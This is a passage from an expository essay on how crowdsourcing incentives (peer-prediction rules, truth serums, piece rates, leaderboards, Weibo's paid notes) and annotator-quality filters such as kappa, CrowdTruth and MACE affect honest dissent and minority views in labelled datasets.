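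Radanovic and colleagues note that payment rules that encourage honest answers by comparing raters' responses to a single item only work if the raters are unrealistically similar. Using many items helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if the rule still assumes that "yes" means the same thing to every rater.

One solution is to learn what each group's answers mean. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2019) sort raters into clusters and apply correlated agreement between them. In the example, the software would learn that a yes from the smaller group goes with a no from the larger one and count that pair as a match. The honest rater would match everyone on the same joke and half of them on different jokes, earning 100 − 50 = +50 points. She would earn no more by copying the larger group. Their guarantee of honesty is only approximate, but Agarwal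 and colleagues found the approximation reasonable on real data, even with a few clusters.

Clustering requires enough answers from each rater to see the pattern. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out how many items two raters must share for a payment rule to reward honesty without any assumptions about how their opinions are related. With three or fewer, the only rule that meets their conditions pays zero on average. With four or five items and yes-or-no answers, there is exactly one, apart from changes of scale. It is based on determinant mutual information, and its expected payment is proportional to

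(share both yes × share both no − share yes/no × share no/yes)²

If two raters agree on every joke and say yes to half, this is (0.5 × 0.5 − 0)² = 0.0625. If they disagree on every joke, it is (0 − 0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.0625. A rater who always disagrees with the other therefore earns as much as one who always agrees, and a rater who always gives the same answer earns nothing. Of the rules so far, this one treats organised dissent most favourably, although a payment based on four items will be very noisy.

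It doesn't protect a dissenter who agrees with most people about most things. Suppose a majority rater objects to five jokes in ten, and the dissenter objects to the same five and also to one about her religion. Paired with him, she earns (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0)² = 0.04 if she is honest and 0.0625 if she conforms on the religious joke. Even if 30 per cent of the pool shares her view, conforming pays 23 per cent more on average than honesty. Clustering doesn't help her, because she labels nine jokes in ten the same way the majority does.

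The guarantee assumes that a rater's only information about each joke is a private yes or no, so any rule she uses to distort her answers must treat every yes the same way. It fails here because she can also see which joke is about her religion. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this gap between what raters notice and what they can report. In its model, each rater has an impression on a continuous scale, and the requester sets a threshold above which she should answer "high".

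Suppose the average impression on a scale is 0, and raters should report "high" if their own impression is above 0.1. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but she thinks there is only a 48 per cent chance that another rater's impression is above the threshold. If she gets a bonus for matching the other rater, she is better off reporting "low". When raters like her do so, the threshold raters actually use rises to perhaps 0.13. Raters just above that then have the same reason to switch, and eventually everyone reports "low".

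Subtracting chance agreement can stop this slide, but Frongillo and colleagues found that the threshold often has only one stable value, which depends on the raters' impressions, not the requester's instructions. A company might define "offensive" strictly and still get labels based on whatever standard its raters drift towards. Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting finer answers, such as low, medium and high, then converting them into two labels, which gives the requester more choice of threshold.

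### Different priors, cut-offs and rankings

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (January 2026) relax the common-prior assumption in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They study a rule that pays a participant according to how much her answer improves an expert's prediction of another participant's answer, so she can be paid without matching the other person. They prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when people have different priors, provided there are many participants and experts and both groups' priors come from the same population.

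The number of people the rule needs depends on how much beliefs vary. If both of the limits Qiu and colleagues place on this variation are 1, their formula shows that about 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying about a yes-or-no question. Fewer might be enough in practice. They tested the rule on language models, not people. With human raters, recruiting enough people may be easier than meeting the condition that everyone comes from the same population, since a religious community missing from the pool of experts can't affect the experts' predictions.

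Most of these proofs concern average scores, but requesters often pay a bonus only to raters above some cut-off. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that this can make lying worthwhile. With a 3-cent constant and a 15 per cent benchmark for yes, the peer truth serum pays 20 cents for matching on yes. Suppose two honest raters agree on yes for 6 per cent of jokes. If one of them instead says yes to everything, she gets the 20 cents whenever the other says yes, which is 15 per cent of the time. Her average falls from 3.9 cents a joke to 3.0, but her chance of the top payment more than doubles, which matters more if only top scores earn anything.

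They therefore look for rules under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, a property called stochastic dominance. One simple method turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but this makes payments depend more on luck. Another, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many yeses and noes each rater's answers should contain. If she gives too many noes, the software picks the excess at random and changes them to yes before scoring. This removes the reward for overusing the common answer on yes-or-no questions. It would presumably also lower the scores of a rater who honestly finds fewer jokes offensive than the requester expected, because the random changes would turn some of her matches into mismatches.

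Rankings avoid that last problem. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks raters to put items in order and pays them for each pair they order the same way as another rater. A strict rater and a lenient one can then agree completely, as the raters in *DisaBench* nearly did. The proof establishes stochastic dominance and allows some raters to be noisier than others.

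But the proof also assumes that all raters perceive the same underlying order, with some error. Suppose 70 per cent of raters rank three jokes A, B, C from most to least offensive, and 30 per cent put C first because it is about their religion, giving C, A, B. The two rankings agree on one pair out of three. An honest rater from the smaller group agrees with a random rater on 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 pairs on average, and would agree on 2.4 if she copied the majority. Paying for agreement on rankings therefore still penalises raters whose values differ from the majority's, although it no longer penalises them for being strict or lenient.

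### Does the serum change what people say?

The best evidence for the serum comes from experiments in which the researchers could detect false answers. Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of names and terms from fields such as art, philosophy and computing, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up. In the serum group, the top-scoring third of participants each earned $25. In the control group, a randomly chosen third did. Some people in each group also received ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

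People in the serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items but about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger among those with a reason to exaggerate. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire. In another experiment, participants received payments based on the serum without being told how it worked, and they claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on. This suggests that raters can learn from the payments themselves, which is useful when the scores favour honesty, but a conspicuous minority could learn to conform in the same way.

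Opinions are harder to test, because nobody can check whether an unusual answer is false. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat a 2021 study by Schoenegger in which the serum had changed the answers to four of seven survey items. Theirs was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They recruited 706 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific and asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements on subjects such as torture, modesty, determinism and moral responsibility. Everyone received £1.15, and each person was randomly assigned to one of four conditions:

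- flat pay only
- flat pay plus £1 for the third of participants with the highest "quality" scores
- flat pay, with a prediction of other people's answers alongside each item
- the serum, with the same predictions, £1 for the top third, and a message that the scoring rewarded honesty

People in the first two groups also made predictions, but only after answering everything, so that the study took about as long in every condition.

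The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-pay group's on any of the seven items, though one came very close (p = 0.007006, against a threshold of 0.007). There is still little sign of a hidden effect. The main test treated the flat-pay group's answers as exact, ignoring their random error, which makes differences too easy to find. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce an average test statistic of about 12, and the seven items averaged 8. The same test found a few differences between other conditions, but they were not significant in tests that allowed for error in both groups.

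The result gives requesters who want anonymous opinions on topics like these a good reason not to use the serum, because participants had to make seven extra estimates per item and the answers were much the same. It is also evidence against the worry that the serum strongly distorts opinions the first time people encounter it.

The study could have missed a smaller effect. Schoenegger and Verheyen designed it to detect a difference equivalent to about 11 people in 100 changing their answer on a yes-or-no question with a 30/70 split. If a third of the minority conformed, only ten in 100 would change their answer. Opposite changes could also cancel out, for example if the serum made some careless people answer properly and some dissenters conform.

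The study also couldn't show whether the serum protects people from pressure to conform, because flat pay doesn't create that pressure. If participants already answered honestly for £1.15, the serum had nothing to correct. A better test would give comparable groups of raters the same divisive items under flat pay, a match bonus or the serum, with enough rounds for them to learn which answers earn money. It would also record each person's opinions before the payments began. Both experiments paid a bonus only to the top third, so the serum's guarantee about average scores didn't strictly apply to either.

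### Which minorities gain

None of these rules protects a minority view just because someone holds it honestly. The Bayesian truth serum protects views that are more common than other people predict, as long as the people who hold them are right to expect this. That may cover many quiet minorities, since people tend to assume that others think as they do, which leads a majority to predict too few dissenters. People are more likely to overestimate the size of a group whose complaints are often in the news, and when they do, the serum penalises its members for answering honestly.

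The peer truth serum and the multi-task rules use earlier answers or the rest of the batch as the benchmark, so the requester's choice of items can determine which raters gain. Under the rule from Dasgupta and Ghosh, a yes to the same joke earns +15 points in a batch where offence is rare and −10 in one where it is common. Requesters who study offence tend to fill their batches with offensive material, which raises the benchmark for a yes.

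## What happens when raters are paid for participation and volume?

If the company drops the match bonus and pays five cents per label regardless of the answer, raters no longer lose money for dissenting, but they don't lose any for being careless either. A rater who spends 30 seconds reading and thinking about each joke labels 120 an hour and earns $6, while one who clicks an answer after ten seconds labels 360 and earns $18.

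The faster rater also contributes three times as many answers to the dataset. If 20 of 100 raters work this way, and everyone works the same hours, those 20 supply 43 per cent of the labels. Suppose 30 per cent of the careful raters' answers are yes. If the careless raters always click "no", the overall share of yes answers falls to 17 per cent. If they click at random, it rises to 39 per cent, but more than half of those yes answers come from raters who never read the joke.

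### Piece rates, hourly pay and fixed fees

Some process-based rewards don't favour speed. An hourly wage, for example, gives raters a reason to work slowly. A fixed fee for a whole task is an intermediate case. Macsim (2026) notes in *The Wizard of Incentive* that Prolific sets its minimum pay by the estimated time a task takes. If a requester pays $2 for a task that should take ten minutes, a rater who finishes in five earns the equivalent of $24 an hour. But if each person can submit only once, hurrying doesn't give anyone more influence over the dataset.

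Points on a leaderboard work like a piece rate, but only for raters who care about their rank. Authorship of the resulting paper, if it requires at least 500 labels, is more like a fixed fee. It gives raters a strong reason to reach 500 but no reason to continue, and a rater who only has time for 300 gets nothing.

Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared three of these schemes in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). They asked 356 workers on Mechanical Turk to look at graphs of the brightness of stars and mark any dips that might come from a passing planet. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew the right answers. Workers earned 3.31 cents per graph, 1.97 cents per mark or 8 cents per minute. The researchers chose these rates to produce similar hourly earnings, which came to $5.58 for workers paid per graph and $4.80 for the other two groups.

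| Pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. On the hardest graphs, they found significantly fewer dips than workers paid per mark. Workers paid by time spent over 60 per cent longer on each graph and were the most accurate overall, even though nobody's pay depended on accuracy. They were also inactive for 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the others, and each graph cost about 4.6 cents instead of 3.3.

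Unpaid volunteers had already examined the same graphs for an astronomy project. They found 51.8 per cent of the dips, and 65.6 per cent of their marks were correct. These results were about as good as the paid workers', but the comparison is rough because the volunteers used a different interface.

Workers paid for each mark reported about 40 per cent more dips per graph than those on a time-based wage, and a smaller share of their marks were correct. Mao and colleagues had suspected that people might "see" more dips when each one earned money, without meaning to cheat. The same could happen with subjective labels if a company pays raters for each offensive passage they highlight. Paying for volume favours no opinion only if every answer earns the same, including "nothing wrong here".

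Even then, rushing may bias the labels. If raters who rush mostly miss things, as the workers on the piece rate did, they will probably miss the kinds of offence that take a second reading to notice.

### Does higher pay buy more care?

In the best-known early study of higher pay per task, workers who were paid more did more tasks but did not do them better. Mao and colleagues summarise this 2009 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which workers received a fixed payment for each task and could do as many as they liked. Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort under a quota, which paid them only after they finished a whole bundle of tasks, than under piece rates.

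Later experiments found that pay can improve quality after all. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* attributes the difference partly to the early tasks, which were relatively easy and left little room to improve. In some of the early studies, the pay differences may also have been too small to matter. Another explanation, from Mason and Watts, is that workers judge what is fair by what the requester offers, so a higher rate soon feels normal.

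In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in an article containing 20 planted ones. Some workers were offered nothing more, some received an extra dollar regardless of their work, and some could earn an extra dollar by finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers in both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered only the base payment. Including the base payment, the conditional bonus cost 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

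Surprisingly, an unconditional dollar made people more careful. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers didn't really believe any payment was unconditional, because a requester on Mechanical Turk can always reject the work. They tested this by telling half of the workers in each group that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. The guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those who got the dollar regardless.

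Guaranteed payment should reassure raters with unusual views that they can safely report what they think. But it also makes some people work less hard, because fear of rejection was part of what kept them careful. Nobody in the spelling experiment had an opinion to hide, so it can't show how much dissent a guarantee would bring out to offset the lost effort.

Fear of rejection can affect how long people work. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped looking at graphs, many said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some thought a rejection would hurt their approval rating, even though pay did not depend on accuracy. A rater who is unsure whether a requester will accept her opinion might stop early for the same reason.

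Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved proofreading and a spot-the-difference task, but had little or no effect on transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech. Workers who spent more time did better on the first two tasks, but time made no significant difference on the other two. They recommend that requesters first run a small trial at a flat rate and check whether slower workers produce better results. When labels are subjective, a requester can measure how long workers take but has no correct answers to judge their results against.

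### An opinion task at a flat rate

Elmalech and Grosz (2017), in *But You Promised*, studied what people do for flat pay when no answer can be wrong. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents to look at 20 pictures of artificial grass and pick the most natural-looking one. The instructions stressed that workers should view every picture before choosing. The links to the pictures weren't clickable, so workers had to open each page deliberately, and the researchers could count how many they opened.

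Only 49 per cent of raters opened all 20 pictures, and 27 per cent chose after seeing fewer than five. All of them submitted valid opinions, so a requester looking only at the answers could not tell who had compared all 20 pictures and who had looked at four.

Elmalech and Grosz then tried four ways to get people to do the whole task, with about 50 people in each group:

- Of those who recorded themselves promising to follow the instructions, 70 per cent opened every picture.
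- Of those who listened to a recording of the promise and clicked to agree, 68 per cent did.
- Ticking a box next to a written promise made no significant difference.
- A timer that prevented workers from finishing within three minutes did not raise the share who opened everything, although fewer people stopped after a handful of pictures.

The timer result is a reason not to judge care by time alone. Elmalech and Grosz suggest that workers who had opened only a few pictures may have just waited for the clock to run out.

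With groups this small, the true effect of the spoken promise could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percentage points, and it might fade if every requester asked for a promise. Still, unlike a match bonus, a promise commits people to looking properly without giving them any reason to prefer one answer, and it costs almost nothing. But 30 per cent of people broke the promise they had just made aloud, and opening a picture is only the minimum that a considered opinion requires.

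### The effective number of raters

Careful work doesn't stop a few people from dominating the dataset. Suppose 100 raters supply 10,000 labels, but five of them do 1,200 each and the other 95 share the remaining 4,000, or about 42 each. The effective number of raters is the number of equally active people who would give the same spread of influence. If n is the number of labels from each rater, it equals

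(sum of n)² / (sum of n²)

Here that is 10,000² divided by about 7.37 million, or roughly 14. If all 100 raters had done 100 labels each, it would be 100.

Suppose 30 of the 100 raters belong to a minority that finds jokes about its religion offensive. If none of the five heavy contributors is a member, the minority supplies about 13 per cent of the labels instead of 30. Volume pay need not work against minorities on average, but it makes their share of the labels depend heavily on who the heavy contributors are. If those five were chosen at random from the 100, there would be one chance in six that none belonged to the minority, and about the same chance that three or more did, which would give the minority at least 47 per cent of the labels.

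Work on real projects can be just as concentrated. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for which workers had written sentences or questions. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the highest possible value because it assumes that everyone outside the top five contributed equally.

| Dataset | People | Examples | Share from the top five | Effective number, at most |
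|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 380 | 402,517 | 22% | 67 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 5,457 | 53% | 12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 11,096 | 70% | 10 |

One person wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. When Geva and colleagues tested a language model on questions by five people whose work it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection. The result was less consistent for the other two datasets. These workers wrote free text, which reflects a person's habits much more than a yes or a no does. But the standards of a rater who supplies many of the labels can still dominate a yes-or-no dataset, just as a prolific writer's phrasing dominates a set of questions.

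Like piece rates, the way requesters select workers can leave a few people producing much of the data. Geva and colleagues describe how requesters commonly pick a small group of good workers and have them produce examples in bulk. Separating the effect of pay from that of selection by comparing datasets is difficult because, as Macsim points out, researchers often describe their payment schemes vaguely or leave them out.

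### Points and leaderboards

Volunteer projects have the same problem. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe a public dataset of chats for training AI assistants. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, which included writing prompts and replies, rating them and ranking competing answers. The volunteers averaged about 46 tasks each, but the researchers report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share, and warn that this could bias the data.

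Volunteers earned points for finishing tasks, with daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. To protect quality, the project made many of the points depend on other people's judgments. A reply gained points if others ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes.

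These rules make the scheme partly consensus-based. They are a sensible way to catch spam, but a volunteer who writes a careful reply that most others dislike also loses points and rises on the Trollboard. Moderators reviewed people on that list instead of banning them automatically, which presumably protected some honest dissenters.

Aya, a project to collect instructions and answers in many languages, had a simpler system. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report that contributors earned two points for writing an example from scratch and up to three for improving an existing one: one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. Contributors could therefore earn more points by editing both the prompt and the answer, whether or not they needed it. The leaderboard could be filtered by language, so speakers of smaller languages could compete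 with one another instead of with the whole project.

The 2,997 registered users lived in 119 countries, and the final dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Participation was very uneven, and the regional pattern was unusual. Asia accounted for 58.8 per cent of contributions and Africa for 27.4 per cent. The rest of the world, including Europe and Latin America, made up 13.8 per cent, even though 42 of the 101 languages on the project's original list were European. Some listed languages received too few contributions to be included, while Wolof, which wasn't on the list, received enough to be added.

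Singh and colleagues don't know why some networks of volunteers stayed motivated for the whole project and others didn't. They suggest that people may differ in how much they value their time, in their beliefs about sharing data, or in how badly they think current technology serves their language. The last of these is an exception to the usual worry about volume, because people who feel left out of existing datasets may work harder to be included in a new one, and points don't discourage that effort.

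### What happened when Weibo began to pay

The Chinese social network Weibo offers a rare chance to see what happens when a platform starts paying contributors. Its users can attach notes to other people's posts, much as in X's Community Notes, but Weibo's own reviewers decide which notes to approve. On 7 May 2025, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for an approved note, for up to three notes a day per account. Only the first approved note on each post earns money. The note's author may also receive the post's advertising revenue if the post turns out to be false or harmful.

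For *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 42,853 notes from 2023 to 2026. They used data from the 90 days before pay began to project how each measure would have developed without it, then compared the projection with the actual results from the 90 days after.

| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
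| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| New contributors | 6.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Quality of notes (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Notes visible on the original post | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

There were about 140 per cent more notes than projected and 71 per cent more active contributors. The typical active contributor went from about 1.4 notes a day to 2.0. The researchers repeated the analysis for 19 earlier dates on which nothing had happened and found no increases this large. The increase in contributors was largest at the start and faded over the following weeks.

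More notes did not clearly lead to more visible corrections. The number of notes still attached to their original posts when the researchers collected the data did not differ significantly from the projection. Likes, comments and reposts per note fell well below projected levels, but that projection assumed an earlier rise would continue.

Average quality matched the projection, although piece rates would be expected to lower it. However, reviewers have to approve each Weibo note, so the payment is not a pure piece rate. The measure of quality is also fairly imprecise, because a language model scored the notes and its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human scores. Given the margin of error, average quality could have fallen or risen by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

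The researchers may also have missed many notes. Weibo announced that it received about 200 a day, but the researchers, who relied on a hashtag and similar markers to find notes, collected an average of 17 a day before the change. If payment made contributors more likely to use the hashtag, part of the measured growth would come from wider use of the hashtag.

The evidence on the topics of notes and the time people spent on them comes from public discussion and interviews with 15 contributors, since none of the nine measures that Lin and colleagues tracked covers either. Money could influence which posts contributors chose to correct. One contributor estimated that a note took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and users complained of rivals who copied others or made little effort. Weibo bases the payment on how misleading a post is, how far it has spread, and how timely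 and useful the note is, not on how long the checking took. Only the first approved note earns anything, so a contributor who spends an extra hour on the evidence may lose the fee to someone faster.

Approval also brings back some of the pressure to please. One contributor compared submitting a note to buying a lottery ticket. Another changed which posts he worked on after customer support explained why one of his notes had failed. Both had to think about what the reviewers wanted, although neither was trying to match other users.

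Over the whole period, the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote 76 per cent of the notes, while 79 per cent of contributors wrote only one. Lin and colleagues cite a figure of 58 per cent for the top tenth on X's Community Notes, which doesn't pay contributors. But they didn't measure concentration separately before and after May 2025, so something other than pay could explain the difference between the platforms.

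### Answers written or suggested by AI

AI makes the problem with piece rates much worse. At five cents a label, a rater who submitted a language model's answer for a new joke every four seconds would earn $45 an hour. If ten of 100 raters did this while the other 90 worked carefully for the same hours, the ten would supply 45 per cent of the labels. If they all used the same model, nearly half the dataset would come from that model.

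Answers from a language model are harder to notice than random clicking, because the model processes the joke and can give a sensible reason for its answer. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that some OpenAssistant volunteers, who received only points for their work, might have used automated methods to enter data, despite considerable efforts to stop people copying replies from elsewhere.

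Requesters can create a similar problem by showing raters a model's suggested label to save time. Say that reading the joke takes 30 seconds and accepting the suggestion takes one more click, while choosing another label and typing a reason takes a further 15 seconds. If the company pays the same for every answer, a rater who always agrees with the model earns about $6 an hour, and one who always disagrees earns $4, a third less. An hourly wage would remove this penalty, and so would asking for a reason whether or not the rater agrees.

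Raters may follow a suggestion even when disagreeing doesn't lower their pay. The false hint in Faltings and colleagues' counting experiment influenced workers on flat pay, and so did Otterbacher's invented "popular tags". Neither experiment involved AI, so they can't show how strongly raters would follow a model's suggestions. But a suggested label is a more direct hint than either, since it answers the same question the rater has to answer.

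Lin and colleagues think AI could help Weibo's contributors find sources and compare evidence, but they say any test of such tools should count the effort of checking the AI's suggestions. A piece rate doesn't pay contributors for that checking.

### People with little time to give

Volume pay favours people with more free time as well as people who rush. If a student has 20 hours a week and a parent has two, and both spend 30 careful seconds on each joke, the student supplies 2,400 labels a week and the parent 240. Paying them by the hour would be fairer to both as workers, but the student would still have ten times as much influence on the dataset.

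This affects minority views if free time differs between groups. If each member of the 30 per cent minority can spare half as much time as everyone else, the minority supplies 18 per cent of the labels. Volunteer projects may be especially prone to this because they select people who can afford to work unpaid. Singh and colleagues report that more than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68 per cent were men.

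A requester who keeps rater-level labels can repair some of the damage by giving each person equal weight, or can prevent it by capping the number of labels per person. The damage is easier to repair than under a match bonus, because honest minority answers are still in the file. But weighting cannot replace answers that nobody gave. Suppose the 10,000 labels in the earlier example cover 2,000 jokes, with five randomly assigned raters each, and none of the five heavy contributors belongs to the minority. About half of the jokes would then have no answer from the minority, compared with 17 per cent if all 100 raters had done an equal share.

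## Can careless answers be removed without removing dissent?

A company that pays the same for every answer still has to deal with labels from raters who clicked without reading. If it removes the labels of raters who agree least with the others, it also removes those of the three people who found the joke offensive, though they are still paid. If it also stops inviting those raters back, they have much the same reason to conform as they would under a bonus for matching.

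This can happen even to raters who pass attention checks. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters judged whether German TikTok comments referred to immigrants and whether they portrayed them negatively. One candidate passed the attention checks in the qualifying test, but the researchers excluded them because they agreed so little with the others about negative portrayal (an average kappa of 0.13). Poor judgement, a misread instruction or a different idea of what counts as negative could each produce a kappa that low.

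Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the raters who agree least also raises agreement, however good their work was. There is no natural place to stop. On the joke, 53 per cent of pairs of raters agree at first. Dropping one of the three raters who answered yes raises that to 61 per cent, dropping two raises it to 75 per cent, and dropping all three raises it to 100 per cent.

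### How three common filters score a rater

Suppose two raters label the same 100 jokes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the other raters agree on which 30 jokes are offensive and which 70 are not.

The first rater, a dissenter, disagrees with them on 60 jokes. She answers "yes, offensive" to 45 of the 70 they find harmless and "no" to 15 of the 30 they find offensive. When the company shows her the jokes again, she gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time. The second rater clicks "no" on everything without reading.

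A kappa filter scores each rater by their average kappa with the other raters. The dissenter matches the others on 40 per cent of jokes. She says yes 60 per cent of the time and they say yes 30 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce 46 per cent agreement, and her kappa is −0.11. The clicker matches the others on 70 per cent of jokes, which is what chance would produce, so the clicker's kappa is 0. If the company removes the lowest scorer, it removes the dissenter.

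CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures from 2014, tries to be fairer to people who disagree about ambiguous items. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, describe how it scores a rater:

1. It measures how similar her answers are to each other rater's, giving more weight to good raters and clear items.
2. It measures how similar her answers are to everyone else's combined answers, again giving more weight to clear items.
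3. It multiplies the two results to get her quality score.
4. It recalculates the weights from the new scores and repeats until the numbers settle.

The weighting helps someone who dissents occasionally. Suppose nine jokes in ten are unanimous and the tenth splits seven to three. On the first pass, the similarity of one of the three yes-raters to the others is 0.92 without the weighting and 0.96 with it. The weighting can't help the dissenter with the 60 disagreements, because everyone else agrees on those jokes and the software treats them as clear. Her score is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the clicker's is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

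MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that each item has one true label. It also assumes that a rater either gives that label, with a probability called her competence, or ignores the item and answers from a fixed habit, such as always clicking "no" or saying "yes" half the time. The software estimates the true labels, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated competence, then rescores the raters against those labels. It repeats these two steps until it finds the values that best fit the raters' answers.

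With two possible labels, and leaving aside any prior assumptions about raters, competence comes to

competence = share of true yeses she calls yes − share of true noes she calls yes

or zero if that is negative. MACE would take the others' answers as the truth here. The dissenter says yes to 50 per cent of the "true" yeses and 64 per cent of the "true" noes, so her competence is zero. The clicker says yes to none of either, so the clicker's is zero too.

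| Score | Dissenter | Always clicks "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with other raters | 40% | 70% |
| Average kappa | −0.11 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| MACE competence | 0 | 0 |

MACE can identify raters who click through without reading. On three language tasks with expert answers, Hovy and colleagues found that its best version's scores for raters correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of questions each rater got right, compared with 0.13 to 0.80 for average kappa. MACE also gives weak raters less weight instead of removing them. But Hovy and colleagues assume that a rater who reads carefully always gives the true label, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. On a subjective question, the model can therefore treat persistent dissent only as a lack of effort.

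### What the filters removed

Testing such filters requires data that still include the spammers' answers. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept every rater's answers, including those of identified spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for safety on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators flagged 19 of the raters as spammers. In the survey behind *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and the researchers flagged 40 of the workers.

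Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters with MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa, removed the lowest scorers one by one, and counted how many people each filter correctly classified as spammers or non-spammers. If nobody is removed, 85 per cent of the raters in DICES-350 and 81 per cent of those in the survey are classified correctly, because they are not spammers. A filter improves on that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

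On the survey, none of the methods did better than removing nobody. At every cut-off, at least half of the people removed were raters whom nobody had flagged. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters. Accuracy peaked when they removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent, which is only two to five people, so even the best setting left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more raters.

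The filters also changed the remaining data. On the survey, average answers stayed close to those of the unflagged workers until a filter had removed about 5 per cent of people, then diverged. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much faster than the other methods. It also reduced the variety of answers more than any other method on both datasets, although it is meant to respect disagreement.

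Most spammers were hard to catch because their answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out were more uniform than honest raters, not more random. Fleisig and colleagues tested how this affects filtering by adding two kinds of artificial spammer. All three filters worked fairly well against spammers who answered at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed against those who always gave the dataset's most common answer, because many honest raters also give that answer on a divisive task.

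MACE identified every one of these fixed spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions. It inferred that this answer was correct nearly everywhere, so a rater who gave it every time appeared competent. The same would happen with a batch of mostly harmless jokes, because a rater who always clicked "no" would nearly always be counted as correct.

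The spammer flags are uncertain. They came from a mixture of manual checks, attention items, timing and the answers themselves. If the checkers treated uniform answers as suspicious, raters who gave uniform answers would be over-represented among those flagged. Some of the flagged raters may also have been honest. Still, neither dataset supports a requester removing a fifth of a pool because of low agreement.

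### One true label per group

NUTMEG, from Ivey and colleagues, changes the assumption in MACE that hurts dissenters most by giving each item a separate true label for each group of raters. It assumes that a rater who is trying gives her own group's label, and her competence score measures how often she does so. If the dissenter belongs to a religious community whose other members object to the same jokes, she now gets a high score, while someone who always clicks "no" still gets a low one.

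Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data because real data don't include raters' true opinions. They created 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of random answering from 0 to 25 per cent. Each item received only five labels. NUTMEG's competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

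The simulation suits NUTMEG because the artificial raters behave almost exactly as the model assumes. Every attentive member of a group gives the same answer, and careless members answer at random. In practice, members of the same group disagree with each other, and spammers often don't answer at random.

Small groups also need many more labels. When the minority made up 30 per cent of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion on 92 per cent of items. When it made up 10 per cent, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that rate. One reason is that with 15 randomly chosen raters, about a fifth of the items would have no label from the minority. The 92 per cent figure also makes the method look a little better than it is. The groups disagreed on only a fifth of items in this test, so copying the majority's opinion would have been right about 80 per cent of the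 time.

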